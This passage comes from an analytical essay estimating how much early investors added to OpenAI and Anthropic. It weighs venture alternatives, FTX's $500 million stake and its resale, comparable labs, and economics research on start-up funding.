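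But Hassabis had worried about the dangers of advanced AI for as long as Tallinn had, and the Financial Times cited people close to Anthropic as saying that Amodei considers him a role model. Semafor took the news as a sign of how concentrated power is at the top of the AI industry. In 2021 those connections probably helped Anthropic more than they would have helped an unknown team. They add possible backers from outside effective altruism, but mostly rich people who already followed AI closely.

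### What the founders had to offer

Tom Brown, one of the seven co-founders, was the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Two others, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led the work on scaling laws with Amodei and others in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers spend more computing power on training it. With *L* for the error and *C* for the computing power, and with the model and its training data growing to match,

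*L ∝ C^(−0.05)*

Ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. An investor who trusted this result knew roughly how much each extra dollar of computing would reduce the error, which is unusual for basic research. But nobody could use the formula to work out what a customer would pay for an 11% smaller error.

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, with "almost no end to this". He thought the idea had become much more widely accepted by 2023. A venture capitalist investing in Anthropic in 2021 therefore had to accept a view that was still unusual even among researchers.

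The founders also lacked a business plan. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei said of the company's start (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). Investors overlook this more easily when they can see a similar product selling. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020, so investors could try it to see what the team could build. If most of the firms Midha approached asked him what GPT-3 was, few of them had tried it.

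Even in 2023, Anthropic was an awkward investment for a venture fund. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, which is about 50 years old, says the firm invested when Anthropic had no revenue and a valuation above $4 billion, and that the deal did not fit any of its funds under the usual rules. His account appears in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese report of a podcast interview. Price was less of an obstacle in 2021, when Anthropic was valued at $845 million and a fund could buy a meaningful share for much less. But the founders did not yet have a working Claude model to show.

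### Refused or uninterested?

Midha's story suggests that Anthropic could not raise its first round from venture firms. Tallinn thinks the founders chose not to, because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. If venture firms were unwilling, then Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied money that was hard to replace. If the founders simply preferred Tallinn, a venture firm might have funded the round instead, though the founders would have liked the result less.

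Midha was well placed to find firms willing to invest. According to a16z's *Anjney Midha*, he had been a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a leading venture firm, where he led the creation of its first dedicated seed fund. His introductions were probably to people who invested in young companies.

20VC advertises the episode with the 21 of 22 firms that said no, which leaves one that did not refuse. If that firm was ready to lead the round, the founders had a venture offer and preferred Tallinn's. If it would only buy a small stake alongside others, they still needed a lead investor. Knowing what that firm offered would be more informative than more refusals.

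An acceptance rate of one in 22 is also less discouraging than it sounds. If every other venture firm had the same independent chance of agreeing, approaching 50 more would have given Anthropic a 90% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − (21/22)^50). But the chances weren't independent, because firms that had never heard of GPT-3 would have refused for the same reason. Approaching that many firms would also have taken months, and the founders felt they were in a hurry.

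Anthropic closed the round about five months after Amodei left OpenAI, which left little time for a long and fruitless search. The price also suggests that the founders did not struggle to raise money. The refusals suggest otherwise, as does the fact that Tallinn did not name a venture firm that made an offer and lost. Most likely, venture interest was real but limited, and the founders had little reason to seek more once Tallinn was willing to lead. In that case, they might have struggled to replace him in May 2021 but still managed it by the end of the year.

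### Labs with similar founders

Other researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind also started companies to train general models, and most of these companies took venture money. The table lists each lab's first large round.

| Lab | Where the founders had worked | Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Cohere | Google | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures |
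| Adept | OpenAI, Google | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock and Addition |
| Inflection | DeepMind, LinkedIn | May 2022 | $225 million | None announced; Greylock took part |
| *ChatGPT released* | | *November 2022* | | |
| Mistral | DeepMind, Meta | June 2023 | $113 million | Lightspeed |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, Apple | September 2024 | $1 billion | None announced; Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia took part |
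| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | July 2025 | $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |

Cohere is the closest match in time. Its co-founder Aidan Gomez had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. A venture firm led Cohere's Series A less than four months after Anthropic's. Tiger Global, an ordinary investment fund, then led a $125 million round for Cohere in February 2022, nine months after Anthropic's first round of the same size. But Cohere was more than two years old by then and already selling access to its models.

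Inflection raised far more than Anthropic, and did so before ChatGPT, but its founders' connections were exceptional. One founder was Reid Hoffman, a Greylock partner and LinkedIn co-founder who had helped OpenAI through its shortage of cash. Amodei was well known among AI researchers in 2021, but he could not bring a venture firm with him.

Adept's founders are the most similar to Anthropic's, and two of them, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had helped invent the transformer. But Adept had a clearer commercial purpose, which was to build software that operates other programs for workers.

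The three labs founded after ChatGPT are poor evidence of what investors would have done in 2021, because by then investors had seen ChatGPT succeed. Mistral raised $113 million within weeks of starting, and another $410 million that December from Andreessen Horowitz and others. Murphy counts more than 70 newer model labs, many of which raise about $1 billion in a Series A, and he expects most of them to end badly. Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi reported in *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* that some former Anthropic researchers were in talks to raise $175 million at that valuation, which is close to Anthropic's own in 2021. Two conventional venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins, were in talks to lead the round together. Few people would infer from these talks that the same firms would have paid that price five years earlier.

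Even the three earlier labs raised their money four months to a year after Anthropic. In June 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, a coding assistant built on a relative of GPT-3. It gave investors their first example of a language model with an obvious everyday use. Anthropic's round may also have helped, because investors considering Cohere or Adept could see that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt had just valued a similar company at $845 million. If that made other investors more willing to invest, some of the venture money in the table depended on Anthropic's round, so it could not have replaced that round.

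The comparison also has survivorship bias, because Cohere, Adept and Inflection are on the list only because they raised enough money for people to hear of them. Suppose four teams of this quality sought $40 million or more before ChatGPT and three raised it. The success rate would be 75%. If twelve teams had sought it and the same number had succeeded, the rate would be 25%, but the table would be the same. Teams that failed may have returned to Google or never resigned. Anthropic's founders were stronger than most, so their chances were better than the average for such teams, but nobody knows what that average was.

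### A first round from venture firms alone

A venture-funded Series A for Anthropic would most likely have raised between $40 million and $100 million, between the summer of 2021 and February 2022. The lower part of that range is based on Cohere and Adept, and the upper part allows for the larger number of experienced people who left OpenAI together. I put the chance of raising at least $40 million by the end of February 2022 at about 70%, and the chance of raising the full $124 million by then at about 25%. There is perhaps a 10% chance that the founders would have raised almost nothing from venture firms before ChatGPT. I based these estimates on three comparable companies and one disputed story about refusals, so a single written offer from the spring of 2021 would change them substantially.

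The founders would have done better than this if the EA-linked investors alone had stayed away. Schmidt could still have invested, and $19 million to $39 million from him would have covered a large part of a round the size of Cohere's. He might also have agreed to lead, though he may have joined partly because Tallinn was leading.

A smaller round would have run out sooner. If Anthropic had spent $5 million a month, an invented but plausible figure, $124 million would have lasted about 25 months and $65 million only 13. A company that raised $65 million in the autumn of 2021 would have been looking for more money in the summer of 2022, when investors were pulling back. Anthropic actually raised its Series B, mostly from FTX, before the pullback became a problem.

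Venture investors would also have wanted to know what the company planned to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, so investors could not simply have insisted on profit. But a lab that needs more cash within a year has to listen to potential investors. Cohere opened its service to customers two months after its Series A, and Adept showed a demonstration within five months. But Inflection took a year to release a chatbot, so the pressure wasn't always immediate.

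Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. With less money and a venture capitalist on the board, it might well have started selling a chatbot in the second half of 2022, possibly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If venture firms had replaced the first investors, the race between the labs could therefore have started a few months earlier, whereas critics of those investors usually assume it would have started later without them.

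## FTX's $500 million stake and its resale

Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B on 29 April 2022, but Sam Bankman-Fried had probably committed most of the money about six months earlier. 虎嗅网's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) dates his $500 million investment, made through his trading firm Alameda Research, to October 2021. Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026) cites the New York Times as placing it in late 2021. Company filings collected in Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) give 28 April 2022 as the closing date. All three dates can be right, because a company can take its lead investor's money first and keep the round open for others.

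The earlier date helps the replacement argument, because investors pulled back during 2022. That April the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 13%, its worst month since 2008, and American interest rates were rising. If Bankman-Fried had refused to invest in October 2021, Anthropic would have had several months to find another investor before the pullback, with most of its $124 million Series A presumably unspent.

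### Who else would have paid $500 million?

FTX supplied 71% of the money Anthropic had raised by the end of April 2022. Anthropic planned to spend the new money on infrastructure for large experiments. It had published safety research, much of it on small models, but had no product to sell.

The announcement named no venture firms or technology companies. Investors other than FTX put in a total of about $80 million. Venture firms may have refused Anthropic again, or the founders may not have asked them after one person had offered $500 million.

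Three similar labs, Cohere, Adept and Inflection, raised a total of $415 million from February to May 2022, less than the $500 million that FTX alone invested in Anthropic that spring.

Venture firms had the money. According to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors*, firms such as Sequoia Capital and Paradigm invested around $2 billion in FTX itself, about four times the $500 million Bankman-Fried put into Anthropic. But FTX was a fast-growing business with customers and revenue. If it had never existed, some of that $2 billion might have gone to AI companies, but probably not much of it to a research lab with 40 staff.

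Bankman-Fried was also willing to take risks that few other investors would, because he was spending other people's money without their permission. Prosecutors found that the $500 million came from FTX's customers, 虎嗅网 reports. His enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary investor would have paid.

A reasonable guess is that other investors would have replaced $100 million to $250 million of FTX's money by the spring of 2022, which implies an additionality of 50% to 80%. There was perhaps a one in ten chance that they would have replaced all of it, most likely through a deal with a large technology company or one of the few funds writing very large cheques at the height of the boom.

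### The price Bankman-Fried paid

The share prices come from Notice.co, except the last, which comes from Forge's *Anthropic stock*.

| Round | Closed | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $2.57 |
| Series B | April 2022 | $11.23 |
| Series C | March 2023 | $11.23 |
| Series D | January 2024 | $30.00 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $589.01 |

FTX held 44,539,240 shares, which come to almost exactly $500 million at the Series B price of $11.2261 each. So FTX paid the Series B price, more than four times what Tallinn's group had paid per share in the first round.

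Axios reported that Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion when Bankman-Fried invested, whereas an earlier press report gave $4 billion. The two figures are consistent if the first is pre-money and the second is post-money, since $3.4 billion plus the $580 million raised is $3.98 billion. In that case, FTX's $500 million bought about 12.6% of the company. The New York Times gives 13.5%, perhaps because it leaves out shares set aside for staff. FTX still held roughly 8% in early 2024, after Anthropic had sold new shares to other investors, and many reports mistakenly give that figure as the size of the original purchase.

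Spark Capital's group paid the same $11.23 a share as FTX in March 2023. By then ChatGPT had made language models famous, and Anthropic had a working model. Either Bankman-Fried had paid a generous price, or the fall in the market had cancelled out a year of progress. The earlier price may also have acted as a floor, because companies try hard not to sell shares for less than they did in the previous round, since doing so alarms staff and existing investors.

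If FTX paid a generous price, the founders would have had to give another investor a larger share of the company for the same money. At half the pre-money valuation, $580 million would have bought about 25% of Anthropic instead of 15%. On those terms, the founders might well have raised less.

The filings suggest that Anthropic may have wanted to raise more than it did. It authorised 87.4 million Series B shares, but the $580 million it raised pays for only 51.7 million. The other 35.8 million would have brought in about $400 million at the same price. If Anthropic authorised them in April 2022, it may have hoped for a bigger round, in which case FTX's money didn't displace other investors. But companies often authorise spare shares, and Anthropic may have added these later for another investor.

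### Selling the stake

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. Anthropic kept the $500 million because it had given shares in return. Those shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to sell them to repay customers.

In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about 29.4 million shares, two thirds of its holding, to about two dozen buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a company tied to Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala, which agreed to pay nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, agreed to pay nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity agreed to pay $44 million.

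About two months later, the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million. Bitcoinist reported that the biggest buyer was G Squared, a venture fund, which paid about $135 million for 4.5 million of them. The two sales raised $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. (Grigera Naón credits Jane Street with the whole $1.34 billion, but that was the total from all the buyers.)

The sales are strong evidence of demand in 2024. The estate had to sell, and buyers usually expect a discount from a forced seller. But they paid $30 a share, the same as investors in Anthropic's Series D, even though FTX's shares had no voting rights. By the end of June 2024, Notice.co estimated the market price at about $37, so the estate could perhaps have asked for more.

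ATIC's purchase is weak evidence that it would have paid $500 million in October 2021, because buying in 2024 was much safer. By then Anthropic had released Claude and attracted Amazon and Google as investors, and its yearly revenue had risen from about $10 million in 2022 to $150 million in 2023, on Notice.co's estimates. At the 2024 price, $500 million bought only 37% as many shares as FTX had received.

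Anthropic received nothing from these secondary sales. The sales may have slightly reduced how much it raised, if some of the buyers would otherwise have bought new shares from the company.

### What the stake would be worth now

Anthropic's shares reached $118.86 on 3 December 2026, which valued the company at $1.57 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). FTX held 7.84% of Anthropic by 2024, but the same shares would now be a smaller percentage because Anthropic has sold many new ones since. Anthropic (2026) announced that its Series H alone raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. At $589.01 a share, that valuation implies about 1.64 billion shares, of which FTX's 44.5 million would have been 2.7%. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) did not adjust for the new shares when it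 multiplied 7.84% by a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The calculation has to allow for a share split as well. Anthropic sold shares to the public for $83 in November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), far below the $589.01 of six months earlier, although the company as a whole had become more valuable. Press estimates that FTX's shares would be worth $30 billion to $35 billion at the proposed offer price imply that each old share became about ten new ones. FTX would then have about 445 million shares, worth:

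| Date | Price | Value of FTX's original shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to April 2022 | $11.23 | $500 million |
| March to June 2024 (actual sales) | $30 | $1.34 billion |
| May 2026, Series H | $589.01 | $26 billion |
| November 2026, public offering | $83 after the split | $37 billion |
| 3 December 2026 | $118.86 after the split | $53 billion |

Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, and the shares are now worth about 40 times what they sold for. But customers were waiting for their money, and in 2024 nobody could be sure the price would keep rising.

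Bankman-Fried had publicly promised to give his fortune away, but the profit from his Anthropic shares went first to FTX's customers and other creditors, then to Mubadala, Jane Street and the other buyers. Tallinn defends his own investments by saying that the profits can pay for safety work, but that defence doesn't apply to FTX's. Any benefit from FTX's investment has to come from what Anthropic did with the money.

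### Funding after FTX collapsed

The collapse also removed Anthropic's largest backer for reasons unrelated to the company. Economists call this a natural experiment, because it changed one thing that researchers could not have changed themselves. Bankman-Fried had supplied most of Anthropic's money, and the founders could reasonably have hoped he would join the next round, but he was under arrest by December 2022. Three companies then invested in Anthropic within a year of the bankruptcy.

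| Date | Investor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022, reported in February 2023 | Google | $300 million to $400 million, in press reports |
| March 2023, announced in May | Spark Capital and others | $450 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion at first, and up to $4 billion |

Even on the lowest figures, that is $2 billion, four times FTX's investment. Anthropic clearly didn't need Bankman-Fried after November 2022. Two of the largest technology companies and a conventional venture firm replaced him, and these are the kind of investors the replacement argument predicts.

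However, the experiment has a serious flaw. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic lost its main backer just as many investors became interested in its technology, so we can't tell how it would have coped with FTX's collapse alone. Google's investment would be the best evidence if Google agreed to it before ChatGPT's release, but it's unclear from press reports when Google did so.

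FTX's collapse is an even weaker test of whether anyone would have replaced its $500 million in the Series B, because FTX had already paid. By the time Google, Spark and Amazon invested, Anthropic had been able to spend that money on staff, computing power and the first version of Claude. If FTX had collapsed in September 2021, Anthropic would have been eight or nine months old, with $124 million from its first round, no working Claude and more than a year to go before ChatGPT. Its next investors would have been judging a very different company from the one that Google and Spark saw.

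### What a smaller round would have paid for

Anthropic would probably have survived without FTX's $500 million. 虎嗅网 credits the money with getting it through a difficult early period, since OpenAI had Microsoft behind it and DeepMind had Google, while Anthropic had no such backer. That disadvantage is plausible, but Anthropic had other funding. Suppose it spent $5 million a month in 2021 and $10 million a month from January 2022. (Both figures are invented, but generous for a company of 40 people.) The Series A and the $80 million from the other Series B investors would then have lasted until about May 2023, by which time Google had invested and Spark's round had closed.

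The harder question is what Anthropic could have trained in the meantime. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed to train a language model at six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. With *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens,

*cost ≈ (6 × N × D ÷ calculations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour*

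Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of 2022, performed about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ useful calculations an hour if it ran at 40% of its top speed. The assumed rental price is $3 an hour per chip.

In December 2021 Anthropic published experiments with a model of 52 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens. By this formula, the training run cost less than $1 million, which the Series A could easily cover. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. A run of that size would have cost about $17 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Sam Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million.

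Besides the final training run, a lab has to pay for smaller test versions, large runs that fail, and staff salaries. If these expenses brought the total to five times the cost of the final run, a model like PaLM would have cost about $85 million. Anthropic could have paid for that in 2022 without FTX's money, but it would have used half its remaining cash. With $150 million from a substitute investor, it could have paid fairly comfortably. It could not have afforded a model on the scale of GPT-4 in either case.

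With FTX's money, Anthropic could have afforded a training run like GPT-4's, but the Claude it released in March 2023 was weaker than GPT-4. The extra money therefore didn't let Anthropic catch up with OpenAI in 2022. It more likely paid for a larger team, more experiments and long-term access to chips, which would have helped Anthropic's later 2023 models more than the first Claude. Anthropic has not published how much of the $580 million it had left when it went back to investors.

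With less money, Anthropic would also have had to choose what to cut. Its safety research needed large models too, since one purpose of the Series B was to study problems that appear only at scale. If the founders had protected the next version of Claude to show new investors, they would have cut mainly research with no commercial use. Protecting the research instead would have slowed Claude's improvement.

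In both cases the shortage would have ended by September 2023. Amazon's first payment was two and a half times FTX's whole investment, so a lab that reached that point with a decent model could have bought most of the chips it had lacked. Losing FTX's money would probably have delayed the models Anthropic released in 2023 by several months, assuming Amazon still chose a smaller Anthropic over its rivals.

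## Money that starts a lab and money that enlarges it

If Ana had kept her $6 million, the invented lab Larkspur would either have closed after two months or stretched its cash until a venture fund offered $4 million. If it had closed, it would have lost the other 58 months of work over the next five years. If it had survived, it would have had $2 million less to spend, which is four months of work at $500,000 a month. If both outcomes were equally likely, her money was worth an average of 31 months of work (half of 58 plus half of 4), although the actual loss would have been either 58 months or 4.

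The same problem affects any single figure for what early money did for the AI labs. To open, a lab needs at least enough money to hire a team and pay for a first round of experiments. Money beyond that mostly lets it do more, or do the same things sooner.

### From salaries to computing

OpenAI's application for charitable status listed a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, though he seems to have provided only $3.75 million. The lab spent its early money mainly on people. Salaries made up 59% of its spending in 2016, based on figures from ProPublica. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned $1.9 million, a sixth of the lab's spending that year.

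By 2018 salaries had fallen to 26% of a much larger budget. OpenAI's total staff pay fell from $14.6 million in 2017 to $13.2 million in 2018, while its computing bill almost quadrupled. Money given to OpenAI in 2016 had helped make it possible to have a team at all, but by 2018 donations mostly let that team run more experiments.

A given sum also buys less time as a lab grows. Open Philanthropy's $30 million equaled seven months of OpenAI's spending in 2018. In November 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI was spending more than $400 million a year on Microsoft's cloud service, so $30 million would have covered less than a month of that bill alone.

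A lab may eventually have so much money that more has no immediate effect. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion in hand when it published its plans to list on the stock market. Another $500 million would hardly have let it do anything sooner, though it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

### A simple model

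The two possible effects of early money fit into one formula:

*expected effect = p × (effect of the lab not existing) + (1 − p) × (effect of a delay)*

Here *p* is the chance that the lab never opens, or has to close, without the money. If the lab survives, the length of the delay is roughly

*delay in months = money that nobody replaces ÷ monthly spending*

The monthly spending should be the rate when the cash would have run short, which may be much higher than the rate when the investor paid. The formula also assumes that the lab never catches up. A lab that later raises more money than it can use may catch up quickly, so the formula often overestimates the delay.

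Estimating *p* is the hard part. Nobody can rerun the history of OpenAI, but economists have studied many ordinary start-ups that narrowly received or narrowly missed early funding.

### Energy companies that narrowly won a grant

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, a number set by a separate office. Companies just above the cutoff for a grant are therefore very similar to those just below it, and comparing them comes close to a random experiment.

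*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a $150,000 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Winners could then apply for a further $1 million. The larger grant had little or no effect on venture funding, though the estimates were imprecise.

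In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell compared the companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often. The $150,000 grant added about 30 of these weighted patents and the $1 million grant added about 20, so the smaller grant produced around ten times as many per dollar. The larger grant had no clear effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Too few companies applied for the larger grant for Howell to use the near-miss comparison, so she compared all winners with all losers. Winners tend to be better companies, so this method should have overstated the larger grant's benefits.

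The larger grant may have done little partly because the strongest companies didn't apply for it. Almost 40% of the companies that won the $150,000 grant never applied for the $1 million one, and a disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

The small grant seems to have worked because companies spent it on showing that their technology worked, not because investors treated it as a mark of quality. If investors had, the officials' rankings should have predicted which companies would do well, but Howell found that the rankings didn't. Nearly all of the 30 venture capitalists she interviewed said they learned nothing from the award. Oscilla Power, which makes electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011, tested its design and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. OpenAI did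 something similar on a larger scale when it showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2.

About 9 in every 100 companies raised venture capital because of the small grant, which suggests that *p* can be well above zero even where most companies' prospects don't change. However, a company that fails to raise venture capital doesn't always close. Howell found no reliable effect on survival in the 2014 version of her paper, though her later summary for NBER does list one. The results also may not carry over fully to AI labs, because they come from ordinary applicants near the cut-off, whereas Anthropic's founders were famous in their field and its Series A was more than 800 times the size of the small grant.

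The pattern probably applies to AI labs better than the numbers do. The small grant helped most when the company was young, its market was immature and venture capital was scarce. All three were true of DeepMind when Peter Thiel invested. But grants seemed to displace private money when they went to larger companies that had already won many.

### Start-ups that narrowly won over a group of angels

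*The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (Kerr, Lerner and Schoar, 2014) makes a similar comparison for angel investors, using records from two American groups whose members meet to hear founders pitch. At Tech Coast Angels in California, members record whether a company interests them. The group funded 17% of the companies that interested 15 to 19 members, but 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. A few more interested members are weak evidence that a company is better, so the paper compares companies on either side of that jump. With similar cases from CommonAngels in Boston, the comparison covers 130 companies that pitched between 2001 and 2006.

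The companies that received money were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to survive for at least four years, and by 2010 they had 16 to 20 more employees. Companies just above the line also survived more often than those just below it, which suggests that the angels did more than choose companies that would have survived anyway. But the companies just above the line were no more likely to raise money later. Kerr and colleagues suggest that money may not be the main thing angel groups provide, since they also give advice and contacts.

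The study's most important detail for the replacement argument is that it excluded companies that withdrew from consideration, most of them because a venture firm had funded them. The angels were replaceable for these companies. If Jaan Tallinn is right that venture firms would gladly have backed Anthropic, it belongs with the companies that withdrew, and the estimates overstate what he added. If Anjney Midha's account of 21 refusals is more accurate, Anthropic was more like the companies in the study, and a survival gap of 20 percentage points or more is a serious possibility. But the two angel groups studied were among the largest and best-run in the country, so the typical angel probably makes less difference.

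### Start-ups that raised money in a boom

The chance of finding a substitute also depends on the date. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first money between 1985 and 2004. Companies first funded in a fairly quiet quarter, when investors were backing few new companies (the 25th percentile), had a 20% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 35% for those first funded in a fairly busy one (the 75th percentile). But the companies from busy quarters that did reach the stock market were worth $54 million more on their first day, and they had more patents. Investors seemed to be taking bigger gambles in busy quarters, not just choosing worse companies.

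Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether busy quarters are simply times when risky new technologies appear. They looked at how much buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so a good year for buyouts leaves venture firms with more cash for reasons unrelated to new inventions. Start-ups funded after those years were riskier too, so plentiful money itself seems to change which companies get backing. "In hot times, everything that would have been funded before gets funded," Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan, and more radical projects get money as well.

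A research lab without a product is the kind of company that investors fund in a boom but not in a slump. Investors must also consider whether anyone will fund the next round. In a separate paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf propose that very novel technologies may need a boom to get through their early years, because fear of a future funding shortage makes investors prefer safer companies.

This supports Tallinn on the Series A, since Anthropic raised it during the peak year for venture funding. If he and the others had declined in the summer of 2022 instead, *p* would have been higher. The findings are less useful for predicting what would have happened to one particular lab, because they describe the average company in thousands. Famous firms also miss famous companies. Bessemer Ventures had the chance to invest in Google, Apple and Intel and turned down all three, and each found money elsewhere.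 (Nobody keeps a list of the good companies that every investor refused.)

### The model for OpenAI and Anthropic

The estimates below count the months of work each lab would have lost over the following five years. For simplicity, a lab that closed counts as losing all 60 months, the same as one that never opened.

If other donors had replaced only half of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, the missing $15 million would have equalled 3.5 months of spending at the 2018 rate of $4.3 million a month. In the urn calculation, which uses invented odds, OpenAI's chance of success falls by 4 percentage points if donors replace half the grant and by 10 if they replace none. A *p* of 1% is close to Dustin Moskovitz's view. OpenAI's accounts are a reason not to set *p* at zero. Its assets exceeded its debts by $7.1 million at the end of 2017 and by only $2.2 million a year later, about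 two weeks' spending. If it had lost a single $10 million payment and not replaced it, it would have owed more than it owned.

Suppose other investors had provided $70 million of Anthropic's $124 million Series A. The missing $54 million would have begun to matter in 2022, and equals 5.4 months at an assumed $10 million a month. The middle value of *p*, 10%, is the rough chance that the founders would have raised almost nothing from venture firms before ChatGPT, and 30% is the chance that they would have raised less than $40 million in time. Someone who trusts Tallinn's account would choose about 2%.

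The effect of losing FTX's $500 million would have depended on how fast Anthropic was spending. If other investors had replaced $175 million of it, Anthropic would have been $325 million short. At $10 million a month, that would cover 32 months of spending, which can't be right, because Amazon's money arrived 17 months after the round closed. Anthropic would have felt the shortage mostly in 2023, when it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on its next model, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. At that rate, $325 million would cover 5.9 months.

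The chance of closure was also lower by then. When Anthropic announced the round, it was already studying how small language models worked and training larger ones to be "helpful and harmless". It probably had enough other cash to last until the spring of 2023. The high value of *p*, 15%, allows for the possibility that Anthropic spent more than assumed or that later investors would have preferred a stronger lab.

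| Money | *p* (low, middle, high) | Delay if the lab survives | Expected months lost (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | 1%, 4%, 10% | 3.5 months | 4, 6, 9 |
| Anthropic's Series A, 2021 | 2%, 10%, 30% | 5.4 months | 6, 11, 22 |
| FTX's stake in Anthropic, 2022 | 1%, 5%, 15% | 5.9 months | 6, 9, 14 |

For every value of *p* in the table, FTX's money saved the least time per dollar. Even with the high value of *p* for FTX and the low values for the others, the OpenAI grant saved nearly five times as much time per dollar as FTX's money, and the Series A saved nearly twice as much. The missing sum is more than 20 times as large in FTX's case as in OpenAI's, but the delay is less than twice as long, because a month at a frontier lab had become much more expensive.

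The lab probably survives in every case, so a defender who says that it "would have existed anyway" is describing the most likely outcome. But if *p* is 10%, the chance that Anthropic never gets going still accounts for more than half of the expected effect of the Series A. For the OpenAI grant, closure matters more than delay once *p* passes about 6%. Two people who agree that a lab would probably have survived can still disagree a great deal about the effect of its early money if one puts *p* at 2% and the other at 15%.

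The table doesn't show whether the Series A or FTX's stake mattered more to Anthropic. With the high value for one and the low value for the other, either could have mattered much more. The totals also depend on the choice of five years. Over ten years, a lab that never opens loses 120 months instead of 60, while the loss from a short delay doesn't change.

### Replacing an investor and replacing a lab

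These are months of one lab's work, not months of progress in AI as a whole. If Anthropic had never opened, Dario Amodei and his colleagues would still have been leading researchers on language models. Some might have gone back to OpenAI, joined Google or started a smaller company. Other people might also have made some of Anthropic's discoveries.

There are two kinds of replacement. Another investor could fund the same lab, or similar work could happen elsewhere if the lab didn't exist. Whether a lab depends on a particular investor is a separate question from how much the lab affects the speed of AI. Someone who values Anthropic's safety research should care most about whether Anthropic would have existed, while someone who fears that AI is moving too fast should care about how much of Anthropic's work would have happened anyway.

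One critic guessed that Anthropic's existence brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, which gives a rough idea of the difference. If the true figure is four months, and losing some fraction of Anthropic's first five years would have removed the same fraction of that speedup, then the Series A brought advanced AI forward by an expected two to six weeks, depending on *p*. Holden Karnofsky, who expected one more lab to matter little, would presumably give a lower estimate.

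Helping to start Anthropic could even have slowed AI down. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the leading lab would have kept some of its best researchers and might have moved faster. It would also have had one fewer rival and been under less pressure to release products. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger, so showing that an investor helped Anthropic to exist doesn't show that the investor sped up AI.

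Research that moves elsewhere also tends to change. In the same summary for NBER, Howell describes a study of researchers at 22 American universities. When federal funding in their area fell, their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, their chance of being named on a patent doubled, and they published less. This was partly because companies replaced some of the government's money and claimed the results. The founders of Anthropic might likewise have gone on training large models inside Google, with less freedom to publish and less say over what Google sold.

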